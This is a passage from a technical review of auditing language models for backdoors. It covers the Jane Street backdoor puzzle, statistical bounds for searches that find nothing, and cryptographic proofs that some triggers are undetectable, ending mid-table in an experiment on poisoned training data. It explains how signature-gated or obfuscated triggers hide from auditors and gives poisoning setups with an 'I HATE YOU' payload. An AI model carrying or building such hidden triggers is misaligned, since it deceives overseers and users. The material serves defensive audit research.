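The Game of Life is a grid of live and dead cells that changes by fixed rules. About 100 people entered. Anyone who found nothing in model 2 or 3 and reported that it was clean would have been wrong.

### Prompting compared with reading the weights

*Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models* describes how two contestants had an AI assistant send the large models a varied set of synthetic prompts. The assistant found nothing of interest. This is not surprising for model 1, whose trigger is very specific. According to *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs*, the model responded normally when a board had "Solve this:" in front of it or used X instead of O. The warm-up trigger was easier to hit by accident, because general mentions of pi often set it off, which Jane Street had not intended.

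More targeted prompting produced convincing false alarms. In *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, model 1 normally wrote a login function that checked a hashed password. It switched to an insecure plaintext check when the system prompt was "Current year: 2025.", but not when the year was 2026. The system prompt "Hello." also caused the switch. Neither prompt was the planted trigger, although the response to the year resembled the backdoor from the sleeper-agents study.

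In March, after six weeks and thousands of prompts, Kruger announced solutions to all three large models. For model 1, the supposed trigger was "Current date: October 2025". With that date in the prompt, the model obeyed a request to write "I hate you" 100 times, but it did not with the other months and years Kruger tried. The official answers contradicted all three solutions. Kruger retracted the solutions and attributed the responses to ordinary role-play by a model trained to follow instructions. Changing the date had shown that the behavior depended on the prompt, but not that anyone had planted the behavior.

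The weights were more informative. One method exaggerates the change that fine-tuning made. If ΔW is the difference between the suspect's weights and the base model's, the auditor builds a new model with weights

$$W(\alpha) = W_{\text{base}} + \alpha\, \Delta W$$

Setting α to 1 gives back the suspect model. At an α of about 5, the warm-up model began writing out the golden ratio without any trigger, and at 10 it mostly wrote gibberish. Once the payload was known, *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models* used GCG to find short working triggers such as "Pi one".

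The same team had less success with the large models, which produced repeated words and passages in several languages. They settled on the repetition of "ODE" as model 1's payload and used GCG to find a string that produced it. As controls, they swapped payloads between the backdoored models, where GCG did much worse, and tried the payloads on the original DeepSeek-V3, where it found no reliable triggers. But the official payload was the Game of Life, so the team may have found a side effect of the fine-tuning. Kruger believes that exaggerating the weights would have revealed the Game of Life unambiguously, but this team's experience makes that doubtful.

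A different method did reveal model 1's trigger. It splits ΔW into its strongest directions and lists the tokens whose embeddings point most nearly the same way. Three entries used it on model 1 and reached different answers:

- *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs* describes finding "O" and ".O" in layers 3 to 5. Google's Gemini model then suggested the Game of Life, which was correct.
- The team that settled on "ODE" found words about clean energy, mostly in much later layers.
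- Kruger's list contained many "." and "O" tokens, but he discarded them as noise and chose "October".

The weights contained a clue to the trigger, but solving the model depended on which layers and tokens a person chose to investigate. Nobody has reported using a similar clue to solve model 2 or 3.

### The rule of three

When a search uses only prompts, an auditor can calculate how much an empty result rules out. Suppose that the auditor draws prompts at random from some source, such as last month's customer chats, and that a share p of the prompts in that source would set off the payload. If the draws are independent, the chance that n prompts all miss it is

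$$(1 - p)^n$$

The auditor then asks how large p could be before an empty result became surprising. By convention, surprising means a chance below 5%, so the limit is the p that solves

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If none of 10,000 prompts triggers the payload, the auditor can be 95% confident that it appears on fewer than about 3 in 10,000 prompts from the same source. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It means that if the true rate were higher, fewer than 5% of such searches would find nothing. For 99% confidence, the limit rises to about 4.6 in 10,000.

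If a service handles a million chats a day, a limit of 3 in 10,000 still allows up to 300 payloads a day. To lower the limit to one in a million, the auditor would need to run three million prompts without seeing a payload.

The calculation also assumes that the oracle detects every payload. If it detects only 80% of them, the limit rises to 3/(0.8 × 10,000), or 3.75 in 10,000. An auditor who doesn't know what the payload looks like won't know what number to use in place of 0.8.

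The independence of the prompts matters even more. Suppose the trigger is a topic, and the 10,000 prompts are 100 rewordings of each of 100 questions. All the rewordings of a question have the same topic, so the auditor has tested only 100 topics, and the limit is about 3%.

The rule applies to searchers as well as prompts. None of the roughly 100 entrants solved Jane Street's model 2. If all of them tried and worked independently, an entrant's chance of success was probably below 3%. Some surely did not try, and others shared ideas, so the actual evidence is weaker.

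### Estimating how much remains unseen

The rule of three uses only the fact that no test found misbehavior. An auditor can learn more from how often the tests still reveal new behavior. Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, compares a fuzzer to an ecologist who catches insects in a rainforest and wants to know how many species are still undiscovered. Each test input corresponds to a captured insect, and its species is whatever the tester decides to record, such as the path the input takes through a program.

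The useful clue is the number of species that have appeared exactly once. If many have, the next catch may well be something new. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next test shows a new species is

$$\hat{U} = \frac{f_1}{n}$$

where f₁ is the number of species seen once and n is the number of tests. To see why this works, suppose that species i turns up with probability p_i on each test. The expected number of species seen exactly once is the sum of n p_i (1 − p_i)ⁿ⁻¹ over all species. Dividing by n leaves

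$$\sum_i p_i (1-p_i)^{n-1}$$

Each term is the chance that a species is absent from the first n − 1 tests and appears on test n. The sum is therefore the chance that test n finds a new species, which is very close to the chance that test n + 1 will.

Böhme ran AFL for a week on an image library, defining a species as a path together with whether the program crashed. After 12 hours, AFL had run 63.6 million inputs, and 447 paths had appeared only once. That gives a discovery probability of about 7 in a million, or one new path for every 142,000 inputs. After 24 hours and 124.8 million inputs, 95 paths had appeared only once, so the expected wait for another new path was about 1.3 million inputs.

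AFL had found no crashes, so any crash would count as a new species. The chance that the next input causes a crash is therefore at most the chance that it reveals a new species. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) describes this as the residual risk after a search that finds no errors.

If only crashes matter and the inputs are independent, the rule of three is tighter. With 124.8 million inputs and no crash, its limit is about one-thirtieth of the Good–Turing estimate. Good–Turing, however, covers every kind of new behavior, including kinds the oracle would not flag. But it is an estimate, not a limit with a stated confidence. If no species has appeared exactly once, the estimate is zero, even though the next test could still find something new.

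For a language model, the auditor has to decide what counts as a species. Suppose a judge model sorts 10,000 responses into kinds of behavior, and 12 kinds appear only once. The estimated chance that the next prompt produces a new kind is then 12 in 10,000. But if the auditor counts every distinct wording as a species, nearly every response is new and the estimate is close to 1. If the categories are broad, the judge may put a politically slanted answer in the same category as a neutral one and not count the slant as a new kind of behavior.

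### What adaptive search does to the estimates

These calculations assume that every test comes from the same source, but a fuzzer uses its results to choose the next inputs. In Böhme's test, the fuzzer AFL had run 70.5% of the library's statements after 10 minutes. Böhme extrapolated from the statements that only one input had reached and predicted 71.7% after 15 minutes, but the actual figure was 83.3%. AFL had changed where it was searching, and nothing about the earlier inputs indicated that it would. Most of the other predictions were good, with 8 of 11 within one percentage point.

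Estimates can also err in the other direction. Böhme estimates the total number of paths that AFL could ever find from the number S seen so far, the number f₁ seen once and the number f₂ seen twice:

$$\hat{S} \approx S + \frac{f_1^2}{2 f_2}$$

After 12 hours, this gave an estimate of 4,944 + 447²/(2 × 70), or about 6,371 paths. After a week, AFL had found 5,392 paths and the estimate had fallen to 5,408, so the 12-hour estimate seems to have been about 18% too high. Böhme found that such errors shrank as AFL ran more inputs, across six programs and a total of 8.2 months of fuzzing.

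Böhme notes that the estimates hold only for inputs that the fuzzer can make from its seeds with its mutations, and running more inputs does not remove this limit. ROSA's fuzzer never reached the Belkin router's backdoor from standard seeds, yet its estimated residual risk would still have fallen as it made fewer new discoveries. The same could happen with a prompt fuzzer whose mutations cannot produce the trigger.

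An auditor can avoid the bias by keeping two separate sets of tests. The fuzzer generates the first set during its search and can adapt without restriction. The auditor calculates any limits only from the second set, a random sample drawn from a fixed source before the search begins.

### Forecasting rare outputs

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) forecast rare outputs from each prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that the prompt produces a given behavior. If the behavior is a fixed text, the auditor can calculate this chance from the model's token probabilities.

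The researchers found that the highest elicitation probability in a set of prompts tends to grow predictably with the size of the set. If Q(n) is the level that about one prompt in n exceeds, the pattern is

$$-\log Q(n) \approx c\, n^{-\beta}$$

where c and β are constants that depend on the model, the behavior and the source of the prompts. The researchers estimate them by fitting a straight line to the ten highest scores in a test set, after transforming each probability p into −log(−log p).

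In this invented example, the auditor has measured the first two rows and wants to predict the others:

| Number of prompts | Highest elicitation probability |
|---|---|
| 100 | 10⁻⁸ |
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁶ |
| 10,000 | 10⁻⁴·⁵ (predicted) |
| 100,000 | 10⁻³·⁴ (predicted) |

Going from 100 to 1,000 prompts shrinks the exponent from 8 to 6. Under the formula, every further tenfold increase also shrinks the exponent to three-quarters of its previous size. A behavior that looks practically impossible in a test of 1,000 prompts could then have a chance of about 1 in 2,400 on the worst of 100,000 prompts.

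Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using sets of 100 to 1,000 prompts to predict the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. Forecasts that are too low are the dangerous ones, because they make a model look safer than it is. This happened 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores.

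The average forecast error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If this average covers the same forecasts as the 72% figure, the other 28% must have been wrong by a factor of at least 3,000 on average.

Jones and colleagues show that small probabilities can add up across many prompts. If each of 100,000 prompts has a 1-in-50,000 chance of producing the behavior, the chance that at least one does is 86%, although no single prompt looks dangerous.

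The method is less suited to backdoors. The auditor must name the behavior in advance, and the researchers assume that the test prompts and later prompts come from the same source. A trigger can also cause a sudden jump in the elicitation probability, which may climb slowly from one in a billion to one in a million among ordinary prompts and then reach nearly 1 on the only prompt that contains the trigger. The auditor would see no hint of the jump in the ten highest test scores unless some of the test prompts contained part of the trigger and the model responded to it.

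### An attacker who picks the input

Let D(x) be the probability that the auditor's source produces prompt x, and let r(x) be the chance that the model responds to x with the payload. The rule of three limits an average over the source:

$$p = \sum_x D(x)\, r(x)$$

An attacker who knows the trigger chooses the prompt x with the highest r(x) instead of drawing prompts from this source. In a working backdoor, this value is close to 1. The average can be arbitrarily small without lowering this maximum, because D(x) may be tiny for every prompt that contains the trigger.

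Suppose a backdoored model behaves identically to a clean one on every prompt without the trigger, but produces the payload almost every time the attacker types the trigger. The auditor's prompt source has a 10⁻²⁰ probability of producing the trigger in any given prompt, so the chance of drawing it at least once in 10,000 prompts is at most 10⁻¹⁶. If the trigger is never drawn, the two models' responses follow exactly the same probabilities, and no statistic calculated from the responses, including Good–Turing estimates and forecasts, can distinguish the models.

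An attacker would aim for a very small D(x). Haselhorst and colleagues argue that a backdoor is useful only if ordinary prompts almost never contain its trigger, since otherwise users would discover it. Choosing prompts adaptively can improve the auditor's chances, but some triggers may be impossible to find with any practical search.

The limits are more useful when the attacker wants ordinary users to set off the backdoor. If a model gives slanted answers about a well-known politician, the harm depends on how often users ask about that politician, which a random sample of real chats measures directly. Even then, the sample has to match the conditions in which people will use the model, because tests run with a November date can't reveal a backdoor that activates only in January.

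### What an audit report can claim

Suppose that an auditor draws 10,000 independent prompts from a company's customer chats and uses an oracle that caught 80% of examples of insecure code in a separate test. The oracle flags nothing. The auditor could properly write:

> We ran the model on 10,000 prompts drawn at random from the company's March chats. With 95% confidence, it writes insecure code of the kinds we tested for on fewer than 4 in 10,000 such prompts. This bound does not cover what the model would do for someone who knows a trigger.

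The calculation only puts an upper limit on how often a payload appears. The chance that someone poisoned the model also depends on who trained it and on what data, so the auditor could not write that the model has no backdoor, or that the chance of one is below 4 in 10,000.

To judge that chance, the auditor needs to know how often the whole search finds a backdoor when there is one. A colleague can measure this by planting backdoors in some copies of the same base model, leaving others clean, and giving them all to searchers who don't know which is which. *can we find whether models have been backdoored* describes a benchmark of models with various backdoors that could serve a similar purpose. Even if the searchers find all 20 planted backdoors, their true hit rate could be as low as 86%, by the calculation behind the rule of three.

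If h is the hit rate and π is the probability of a backdoor before the search, then the probability after an empty search is

$$\frac{\pi(1-h)}{\pi(1-h) + (1-\pi)}$$

assuming that the search raises no false alarms on clean models. Starting from a 10% suspicion, the results are:

| Hit rate | Probability of a backdoor after finding nothing |
|---|---|
| 90% | 1.1% |
| 50% | 5.3% |
| 3% | 9.7% |

Roughly 3% of Jane Street's entrants solved model 1. When a backdoor is that hard to find, a typical entrant's failure to find one is very weak evidence that none exists.

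A hit rate also applies only to backdoors like the planted ones. *A public $51.2K backdoor-recovery challenge* describes another public contest, in which the organizers hid a live trigger in one of seven models and tried published scanners on it. It reports that every scanner designed for language models missed the backdoor, and that a couple ranked a clean model as more suspicious. This shows that a good record on familiar backdoors may not carry over to others, but not how the scanners would do on a typical backdoor, because the organizers chose this one.

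The report should therefore list what the search varied. *SilentCall* (2026), a study of backdoors that make agents misuse tools covertly, recommends varying the context, the available tools and the sampling randomness, and searching more intensively where behavior starts to shift. It also recommends judging an agent by its actions as well as its answers. Because such a search adapts to what it finds, the auditor should report how often it detects planted backdoors, and give a limit such as 3 in 10,000 only for the separate random sample.

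## Triggers that no efficient search can find

Cryptographers have proved, under standard assumptions, that a model can have triggers that no efficient search will find, even if the auditor can read all the weights and adapt the search to earlier results. These proofs assume that the attacker controls the training or edits the finished model, so they don't show whether poisoned training data alone could produce such triggers.

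### Problems that are easy to check but hard to solve

A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to reverse. For example, a computer can multiply two large primes almost instantly, but if the primes are large enough, nobody knows a practical way to recover them from the product on an ordinary computer. Cryptographers also design hash functions, like those that stop a fuzzer, to be one-way.

Cryptographers define "easy" and "hard" using a security parameter n, roughly the length of the secret key. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n³. A problem is hard if every efficient algorithm has only a negligible chance of solving it, meaning that as n grows, the chance eventually falls below 1/n, 1/n², 1/n³ and so on for every fixed power of n. When n is 256, n³ is about 17 million, while the number of possible keys, 2ⁿ, is about 10⁷⁷.

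A digital signature shows that a message came from the holder of a secret key. A phone, for instance, checks the manufacturer's signature before it installs an update. The manufacturer keeps a signing key secret and publishes a verification key. It uses the signing key to compute a signature for each message, and anyone can use the verification key to check whether a signature fits a message. The scheme is secure if nobody without the signing key can efficiently produce a new valid signature, even after seeing signatures on many messages of their choice. Any one-way function is enough to construct such a scheme.

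Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist. A proof would also settle the P versus NP problem, which asks whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. The News International's *AI and P vs NP problem* (2026) describes the problem as unsolved. If all such problems were quick to solve, forging signatures would be quick too, because anyone can quickly check a signature. The theorems about backdoors therefore depend on the unproven assumption that certain problems are hard.

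### Two definitions of "undetectable"

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for judging loan applications. The company keeps a secret backdoor key, which lets it get any application approved by changing a few minor details. It can then sell this service to applicants.

Their definitions compare an honest training procedure, which produces a model h, with the attacker's procedure, which produces a model h̃ and a backdoor key. A test A examines one model and outputs 1 if it judges the model backdoored. The backdoor is black-box undetectable if every efficient test that can only query the model satisfies

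$$\left| \Pr[A^{h} = 1] - \Pr[A^{\tilde h} = 1] \right| \le \text{negl}(n)$$

where negl(n) is a negligible quantity and the superscript is the model that A can query. The backdoor is white-box undetectable if the same is true of every efficient test that receives a complete description of the model, including its weights:

$$\left| \Pr[A(h) = 1] - \Pr[A(\tilde h) = 1] \right| \le \text{negl}(n)$$

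In both cases, a test that flags 3% of honest models will flag almost exactly 3% of backdoored ones, so it can't distinguish them. The definitions depend on a particular honest procedure. If that procedure already produces unusual models, an attacker has more ways to hide a backdoor.

### Finding a trigger would mean forging a signature

The most general result of Goldwasser and colleagues applies to any model. Suppose that an input x contains a message m and a string s, and that x is a trigger only if s is a valid signature on m:

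$$C(x) = 1 \iff \text{Verify}(vk, m, s) = \text{accept}$$

The verification key vk is part of the model, but the attacker keeps the signing key. The argument that no efficient search can find a trigger has five steps:

1. The clean and backdoored models give the same answer on every input that lacks a valid signature.
2. Any input on which they differ must therefore contain a valid signature.
3. Suppose that some efficient search can find such an input. It may read the backdoored model's weights, but these contain only the verification key.
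4. A forger who has only the verification key could then set up a model of this kind, run the search on it, and read a valid signature from the result.
5. This contradicts the assumption that forgery is hard, so no such search exists.

In terms of probabilities,

$$\Pr[\text{search finds a difference}] \le \Pr[\text{forgery succeeds}] \le \text{negl}(n)$$

The proof makes no assumption about how the search works, so it also covers methods that nobody has invented yet. It implies black-box undetectability, because a tester who never tries an input on which the clean and backdoored models differ gets identical answers from both. For the same reason, querying a clean reference model doesn't help.

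Step 1 excludes many of the backdoors that researchers have studied. Several models poisoned by Bullwinkel and colleagues responded to fragments of their triggers, so their trigger conditions were much looser than a signature check. The theorem does not guarantee that such triggers are hard to find.

The theorem also covers only inputs on which the two models differ. An auditor may still find a jailbreak that works on both, but it would provide no information about the backdoor.

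### How coverage, mutation and seeds lose their feedback

A model with a signature check runs it on every input, so an auditor who can read the activations will see the check's internal values change from prompt to prompt. A fuzzer could count new patterns in these values as coverage. But if this guidance let the fuzzer find a trigger efficiently, it would be forging signatures efficiently, which a secure signature scheme rules out. Coverage can therefore keep rising without bringing the search usefully closer to a trigger.

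The methods that get fuzzers past fixed values and checksums in ordinary programs also fail against a signature check, because the check gives no usable sign that a signature is partly right and never computes a valid one that the fuzzer could copy.

Mutations therefore cannot build up a trigger in small, recognizable steps. Mutating a valid trigger doesn't help much either, because changing the message normally invalidates its signature. This leaves the search close to blind guessing. Designers often aim for signature schemes in which the best known attack takes about 2¹²⁸ steps, or roughly 10¹⁹ years at a trillion steps a second.

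Prompting the model to leak better seeds doesn't help either, because the model does not contain the signing key. The auditor might still obtain a real trigger from a log of an attack. Reusing that trigger would demonstrate the backdoor, but would not help the auditor make a different one. Goldwasser and colleagues call this property non-replicability and prove that it holds even for someone who has chosen many inputs and seen their triggered versions.

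### Hiding a backdoor from someone who can read the weights

Goldwasser and colleagues acknowledge that someone who inspects a model with the signature-based backdoor may be able to tell that the backdoor is there, without being able to find a trigger. Their white-box undetectability result rules this out, but only for much simpler models.

These models are networks with one hidden layer. The honest procedure fills that layer with random numbers from a normal distribution (a bell curve) and trains only the output weights. The attacker follows the same procedure on the same data but takes the random numbers from a different source. An efficient test that could distinguish the finished models would also distinguish the two sources, and could therefore be used to solve certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that cryptographers believe are hard even for quantum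 computers.

If the assumption holds, no efficient test can detect the backdoor, even if the test has access to all the weights and the training data. The bank could check that the company ran exactly the agreed training program and still receive a backdoored model, unless it also checked where the random numbers came from. Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar result for another kind of one-layer network, using a different hardness assumption.

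Language models are far outside this class because they have many layers and training changes almost all of their weights. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) adds that the proof needs the honest weights to come from a known random distribution, but no simple formula describes the distribution of a pretrained model's weights. Goldwasser and colleagues call their result a proof of concept and leave open whether such a backdoor could survive further training of the random layer.

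The result also hides the backdoor's existence without making its triggers hard to find. In the lattice-based version, the attacker turns any input into a trigger by adding the same secret change, so one example can reveal the key. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) points out that an outsider without the key can efficiently find changes that are at least as powerful. An auditor who found one would not know whether the model was backdoored, because honest models of this type have the same weakness.

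Bogdanov and colleagues prove a stronger result for some deeper networks. It requires a fixed, random first layer that compresses the input, later layers that neither magnify nor shrink differences too much, and inputs that are whole numbers from a limited range. The backdoor key lets its holder change any input substantially while barely changing the model's output, which nobody can do efficiently without the key. The honest and backdoored models follow almost the same probability distribution, so even unlimited computing power gives a tester only a small advantage in telling them apart. Honest models also have pairs of very different inputs with nearly the same output, but nobody knows them. The main difference is therefore the attacker's knowledge, which inspecting the model cannot reveal.

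### How secure the assumptions are

In July 2026, Bogdanov and colleagues wrote that neural networks had not broken any standard cryptographic method and that nobody expected them to. On December 2, US security agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptographic systems now in use. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that the agencies said the discoveries posed no immediate and widespread threat. The agencies did not name the affected systems, according to Paoletto in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) distinguishes these disclosures from research on lattice cryptography that Anthropic published on November 30.

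Breaking one signature scheme would not help auditors much in general, because an attacker could switch to another. The signature theorem fails completely only if no one-way functions exist. The white-box results are more vulnerable because each depends on the hardness of particular problems. An efficient solution to the lattice problems behind some of these backdoors would remove the proof that they are undetectable, but auditors would still need to turn the solution into a working test.

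### A game in which the defender sees the input

*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies an easier task than searching for a trigger. The defender is given a model and one input, and must decide whether that input is a trigger. A monitor that checks incoming prompts has this task.

They describe it as a game about functions that answer 0 or 1:

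1. The attacker chooses an original function f from some class of functions, and a distribution D of inputs.
2. The game draws a trigger x* at random from D.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from the same class. It must differ from f on x*, but on no more than a share ε of inputs from D.
4. With equal probability, the defender receives either f with a random input or f* with x*, and has to decide which.

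The attacker knows the defender's method, and the defender can examine the whole function. The random choice in step 2 makes defense possible. If the attacker could choose both functions after seeing x*, they could start with a function that already treated x* as an exception and "backdoor" it by removing the exception. The defender then could not tell which function was the original.

With unlimited computing power, the defender's best guaranteed chance of winning is

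$$\max\!\left(\tfrac{1}{2},\; 1 - \Theta\big(\text{VC} \cdot \varepsilon\big)\right)$$

Here VC is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, which measures how flexible the class is. It is the size of the largest set of inputs on which the class can produce every possible pattern of answers. Θ means "proportional to, within constant factors". A smaller ε therefore helps a defender who already has the input, because a backdoor that changes very few other answers leaves plenty of clean evidence about what the answer should be. In a search, by contrast, a rarer trigger is harder to find.

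### Why efficient learning gives an efficient defense

The defender can use that evidence if the class is efficiently learnable. A class is efficiently learnable if some efficient algorithm can, with high probability, closely approximate any function in the class, given random inputs and the function's outputs on them. The algorithm must work for every distribution of inputs.

The defender draws random inputs, labels them with the suspect function's outputs, and trains a new function on them. The new function predicts the output for the input being tested. The defender repeats this with fresh random inputs and takes a majority vote of the predictions. If the majority prediction differs from the suspect function's output, the defender flags the tested input as a trigger.

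Suppose that the backdoor changes one answer in a million. The proof then uses about 200,000 random inputs for each new function. The chance that any of them has a changed answer is at most

$$200{,}000 \times \frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000} = 20\%$$

At least 80% of the new functions are therefore trained only on clean answers. If the learning algorithm is accurate enough, most of these will predict the original answer on x*, and the vote corrects for the rest.

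The random trigger matters here too, because a learning algorithm that is right on 99.9% of inputs from D is also right 99.9% of the time on a trigger drawn at random from D. But real attackers usually choose their own triggers, and could choose an input on which the algorithm tends to be wrong.

The method would also take a lot of computation for a language model, because the proof requires training more than 900 new functions from scratch to reach 99% confidence. A practical version might need far fewer. However, nobody has shown that language models are efficiently learnable in this sense, so the guarantee may not apply to them.

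### How obfuscation defeats the defender

Christiano and colleagues also prove that this defense cannot work for every class. They consider Boolean circuits, which compute an answer by combining simple logical operations such as "and" and "or". If one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation both exist, no efficient defender can do noticeably better than a coin toss against general circuits of reasonable size.

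Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it behaves the same but is hard to understand. With indistinguishability obfuscation, if two programs of the same size always give the same answers, no efficient test can tell their obfuscated versions apart. The proof uses this to connect the honest case to the backdoored one through a chain of pairs, each indistinguishable from the next:

$$(f, x) \approx (f, x^*) \approx (\tilde f, x^*) \approx (f^*, x^*)$$

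The original function f gives answers that look random to anyone who doesn't know its secret key. The first two pairs are equivalent because x and x* are both random inputs. The function f̃ gives the same answers as f, but it stores the answer to x* separately, without the information needed to recompute it. Obfuscation hides this difference. The function f* stores the opposite answer to x*, and the defender cannot tell it from the correct answer because the correct answer looks like a random bit.

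The defender fails even with the complete function and the trigger itself. Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce this construction, but they find it much more plausible that a trained model could be obfuscated in the looser sense of being hard to interpret.

Later work, including *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024), extends cryptographic backdoors to obfuscated neural networks and language models, but indistinguishability obfuscation remains far too slow for practical use.

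### Examining how the model reaches an answer

Defense can be easier than learning when the defender can follow the computation. A decision tree, for example, applies a series of yes-or-no tests to an input. If inputs are uniformly random, each test halves the share of inputs still on a path, so a path that only one input in a million follows has about 20 tests. Christiano and colleagues prove that a defender can detect triggers in reasonably small trees by checking whether an input's path is unusually long. This takes one run of the tree and no training.

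The same idea can fail for other kinds of functions. Christiano and colleagues describe a logical formula that differs from a simpler one on exactly one input. On random inputs, every operation in the formula still receives each possible combination of values at least one-eighth of the time. A coverage measure that recorded these combinations would soon reach 100%, so the trigger would add nothing new. Rewriting the formula in a certain equivalent form exposes a part that is active only on the trigger, but a defender would first have to find that form.

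### What the theorems leave open

The three main impossibility results rule out different things:

| Result | Models covered | What no efficient auditor can do |
|---|---|---|
| Signature triggers | Any model | Find an input on which the clean and backdoored models differ |
| White-box undetectability | Certain networks with one hidden layer | Tell a backdoored model from an honest one |
| Obfuscated circuits | General Boolean circuits | Reliably recognize a trigger, even when given it |

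An auditor may still notice a signature check in a model's weights, where it would have no obvious legitimate purpose. An auditor who recovered the verification key would know the trigger condition but could not produce a trigger. They could still run the check themselves and block every input with a valid signature. Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide the check in their general construction, though they think an attacker could sometimes hide it.

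Controlling how the weights are produced may still prevent a backdoor that inspecting the finished weights cannot reveal. In the white-box construction, the attacker only has to tamper with the random numbers used in training. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the client could supply these numbers, require proof that the trainer sampled them correctly, or have several servers generate them jointly, with at least one server being honest. The trainer would also have to prove that it ran the agreed program, which takes considerably more computing than the training itself. This works less well when the client is paying for expertise, because there may be no agreed program to check.

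Information about how a model was made can help even against obfuscation. In Christiano and colleagues' proof, a defender who had the original secret key could easily recognize the trigger. Similarly, a developer's training records might reveal something an auditor could not learn from the weights.

The theorems also don't rule out removing a backdoor that nobody can detect. Goldwasser and colleagues analyze a defense that runs the model on several randomly noised copies of each input and averages the answers. An attacker's changes to the input can't affect the average much if they are much smaller than the noise. The defense works without finding the backdoor, but it requires a limit on the size of the attacker's changes, and too much noise makes the model less accurate.

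Further training is a less certain remedy. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that an attacker can convert any network into one that gives the same answers but does not change under gradient descent, the standard training method. Fine-tuning such a model would leave the backdoor intact, although the model's failure to change would look suspicious.

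## Whether poisoned training data can produce such triggers

The attackers in those proofs write the weights themselves or tamper with the training program. An attacker with less control may only be able to add poisoned examples to someone else's training data. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) argues that such an attacker cannot give a trigger condition the protection of a digital signature. If training can install the condition from labeled examples, a defender with as many labeled examples can learn it too.

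### What counts as poisoning

As before, C(x) is 1 if x is a trigger and 0 otherwise. Under Kaneko's definition, a training procedure counts as poisoning if the only part of it that depends on C is a set of labeled examples:

$$S = \{(x_1, C(x_1)), \ldots, (x_m, C(x_m))\}$$

In practice, the label is the answer the attacker attaches to each prompt, which is the payload if the prompt contains the trigger and a normal answer otherwise. The inputs are drawn independently from a distribution D. The attacker may choose D to suit C, for example by making half of its prompts contain the trigger, and may also run the training. But the architecture, starting weights, settings and random numbers must not depend on C, and the backdoor must work on new inputs drawn from D.

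A backdoor works if the model produces the payload on at least a share 1 − ε₁ of triggers and on at most a share ε₀ of other inputs. The second condition excludes models that always produce the payload, which have a perfect attack success rate but don't depend on a trigger.

### Why installing a condition means learning it

Suppose that the attacker succeeds. Anyone who can recognize the payload can use the finished model to classify inputs, by running it on an input and checking whether the payload appears. If B(M, x) is 1 when model M produces the payload on x, this classifier is

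$$h_S(x) = B(\text{Train}(S), x)$$

The classifier's information about C came entirely from the labeled examples in S, so training followed by this check is a learning algorithm for C. The classifier's error on inputs from D is at most the larger of ε₁ and ε₀. If the backdoor misses 5% of triggers and wrongly responds to 2% of other inputs, the classifier is wrong at most 5% of the time. A defender with an equally large sample from D can run the same training and expect an equally good classifier.

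This leaves two possibilities:

- If an efficient algorithm can learn C from labeled examples, the defender needs no more of them than the attacker used.
- If no efficient algorithm can learn C, then no efficient poisoning procedure can install it.

A secret key doesn't help the attacker. If the model receives the key in its system prompt, an auditor with full access can read it there. If the key is in the weights, the model learned it from the labels, so the same argument applies. Kaneko also extends the result to poisoning of the preference ratings that some developers use for reinforcement learning.

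### Routes that the argument leaves out

*Backdoors in ML Models* (Choi and Wu, 2026) lists four things an attacker might change: the training data, the randomness used in training, the training algorithm and the finished model. Kaneko's result covers only some changes to the training data.

| How information about the trigger condition enters | Example | Covered |
|---|---|---|
| Labels of poisoned examples | A phrase paired with the payload | Yes |
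| A key supplied with the prompt | A key in the system prompt | Yes |
| Training inputs designed around the secret | Inputs optimized using the key | No |
| Randomness of training | The random first layer used by Bogdanov and colleagues | No |
| Direct changes to the model | A signature check added to the weights | No |
| An outside service | A website that checks signatures | No |

The cryptographic backdoors of Goldwasser and colleagues use the excluded routes, and the attacker in Christiano and colleagues' game chooses the backdoored function directly, so their results are compatible with Kaneko's.

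### An easy secret and a hard one

Kaneko tested the argument on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Qwen2.5, Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma 2. The inputs were sequences of 16 random whole numbers from 0 to 1,023, and the payload was "I HATE YOU". The trigger condition used 16 secret weights:

$$C(x) = 1 \iff (w_1 x_1 + \cdots + w_{16} x_{16}) \bmod 1024 \ge 512$$

In the easy version, one weight is 1 and the others are 0, so the model only has to learn which position matters and check whether the number there is at least 512. In the hard version, every weight is random.

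In a small example of the hard version, an input of three numbers is a trigger if their weighted sum, divided by 10, leaves a remainder above 5. With weights of 3, 7 and 4, the input (2, 5, 9) gives 6 + 35 + 36 = 77, which leaves a remainder of 7, so it is a trigger. Changing the 9 to an 8 gives 73, which leaves 3, so it is not. Cryptographers believe that recovering the weights from labeled examples is hard when the sequences are long enough.

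The defender fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same base model to say whether an input was a trigger, using as many labeled examples as the attacker. Both scores average the accuracy on triggers and on other inputs, so guessing gives 0.5. For the easy rule, the averages over the four models were:

| Triggers in the training data | Attacker's accuracy | Defender's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
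| 100 | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| 1,000 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
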